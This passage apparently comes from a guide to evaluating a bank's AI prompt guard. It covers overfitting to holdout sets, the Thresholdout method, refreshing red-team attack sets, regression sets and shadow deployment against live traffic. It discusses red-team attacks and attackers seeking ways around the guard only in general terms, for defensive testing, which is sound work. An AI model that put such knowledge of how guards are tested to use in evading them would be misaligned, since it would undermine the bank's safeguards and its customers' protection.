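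The analyst used the holdout set only to check which numbers seemed useful, not to train in the usual sense. But after thousands of checks, the analyst had selected the numbers that happened to fit those examples. Guard developers do something similar, with far fewer checks, when they keep each change that raises the score on a development set.

Dwork and colleagues also propose a remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst can't see the holdout set, and the algorithm answers each question as follows:

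- If the training and holdout results differ by less than a limit T, it returns the training result.
- If they differ by more, it returns the holdout result with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.

The algorithm also adds noise to T. As long as the two results agree, the analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout set and can ask a very large number of questions. The algorithm stops answering when the budget runs out. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result.

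The bank can't use this method directly for its categories. The experiment had 10,000 holdout examples and set T at four percentage points, though the mathematical guarantee would have required a larger T. With only 200 prompts in a category, the answers would be too coarse to compare two versions. But the bank can still apply the underlying principle that developers should learn as little as possible from each test. The organiser can tell them only whether a version passed, and keep the scores and the missed prompts private.

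### Replacing prompts and keeping a regression set

The bank can keep its reserved set useful for longer by using it only on the few versions that have already passed on development data, and by logging every use of both the development and reserved sets.

The other remedy is for the bank to have its red team write a new batch of attacks every three months and to run both versions on it. Running only the new version would be misleading, because a fall in recall could come from a worse guard or from harder prompts. Collecting only prompts that got past the old version would make almost any other guard look better. For a fair comparison, the team should write the prompts without consulting either version, or spend equal effort on attacking each.

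Developers will also want to train on the attacks that the guard missed, since these are the most useful examples they have. Each time they move one into training, the bank should do three things:

1. It removes the prompt from the test file, together with all variants of the same seed.
2. It adds a new prompt with the same harm category and evasion family but a new seed and a new wrapper.
3. It puts one of the removed variants, which the developers may not train on, into a regression set.

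If the bank skips the replacement, the test loses its hardest prompts and recall rises even if the guard hasn't improved.

A regression set contains prompts that an earlier version got wrong and a later one got right, including harmless prompts that used to trigger false alarms. Every new version has to pass all of them. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* applies this rule to its whole suite of tests, which grew from 122 to 563 as the system developed. The bank should expect perfect recall on a regression set, so it must keep the set out of its recall figures.

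To save time between full tests, developers can run a smaller set of prompts whose verdicts are likely to change. Kübler and colleagues looked for such items in a large benchmark. They ran a model ten times with some randomness and discarded the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This removed almost half the questions but kept 86% to 89% of the changes caused by two kinds of compression. A shortened set is not enough to decide on release, because it leaves out attacks that every earlier version caught easily, and a new version may fail on those.

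### Scoring live traffic without blocking anyone

A version that passes all these tests has still not been run on messages from the bank's real customers. The next step is a shadow deployment, in which the application records the new guard's verdicts on live traffic while the old guard still controls what gets blocked.

Cunningham and colleagues did this from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 with the production system they built to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first stage, a probe, sent about 5.5% of all traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. The system judges the prompt and the reply together, so these are not the rates of an input guard alone.

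Even if every flag was a mistake, the system would have blocked only about one harmless exchange in 2,000. Public collections such as WildChat give weaker evidence about this rate, since their users may write about different things.

The bank can learn more by comparing the two guards' verdicts. At 10,000 conversations a day, it sees about 300,000 in a month. Suppose both guards flag 200 of them, the old one alone flags another 100, and the new one alone flags another 130. Reviewers then need to read only the 230 conversations on which the guards disagree, without knowing which guard flagged each one.

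| | Conversations | Attacks | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the old guard flags | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| Only the new guard flags | 130 | 20 | 110 |

The new guard catches 15 more attacks a month and makes 15 more false alarms. To measure these differences, we only need to label the conversations on which the guards disagree. The guards agree on the other 299,770, so those don't affect the comparison, as in the McNemar test.

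A shadow deployment can't measure recall, because attacks that both guards miss go undetected. It also can't show how attackers will respond to the new guard, because the guard hasn't blocked anyone yet and attackers have had no reason to look for a way around it.
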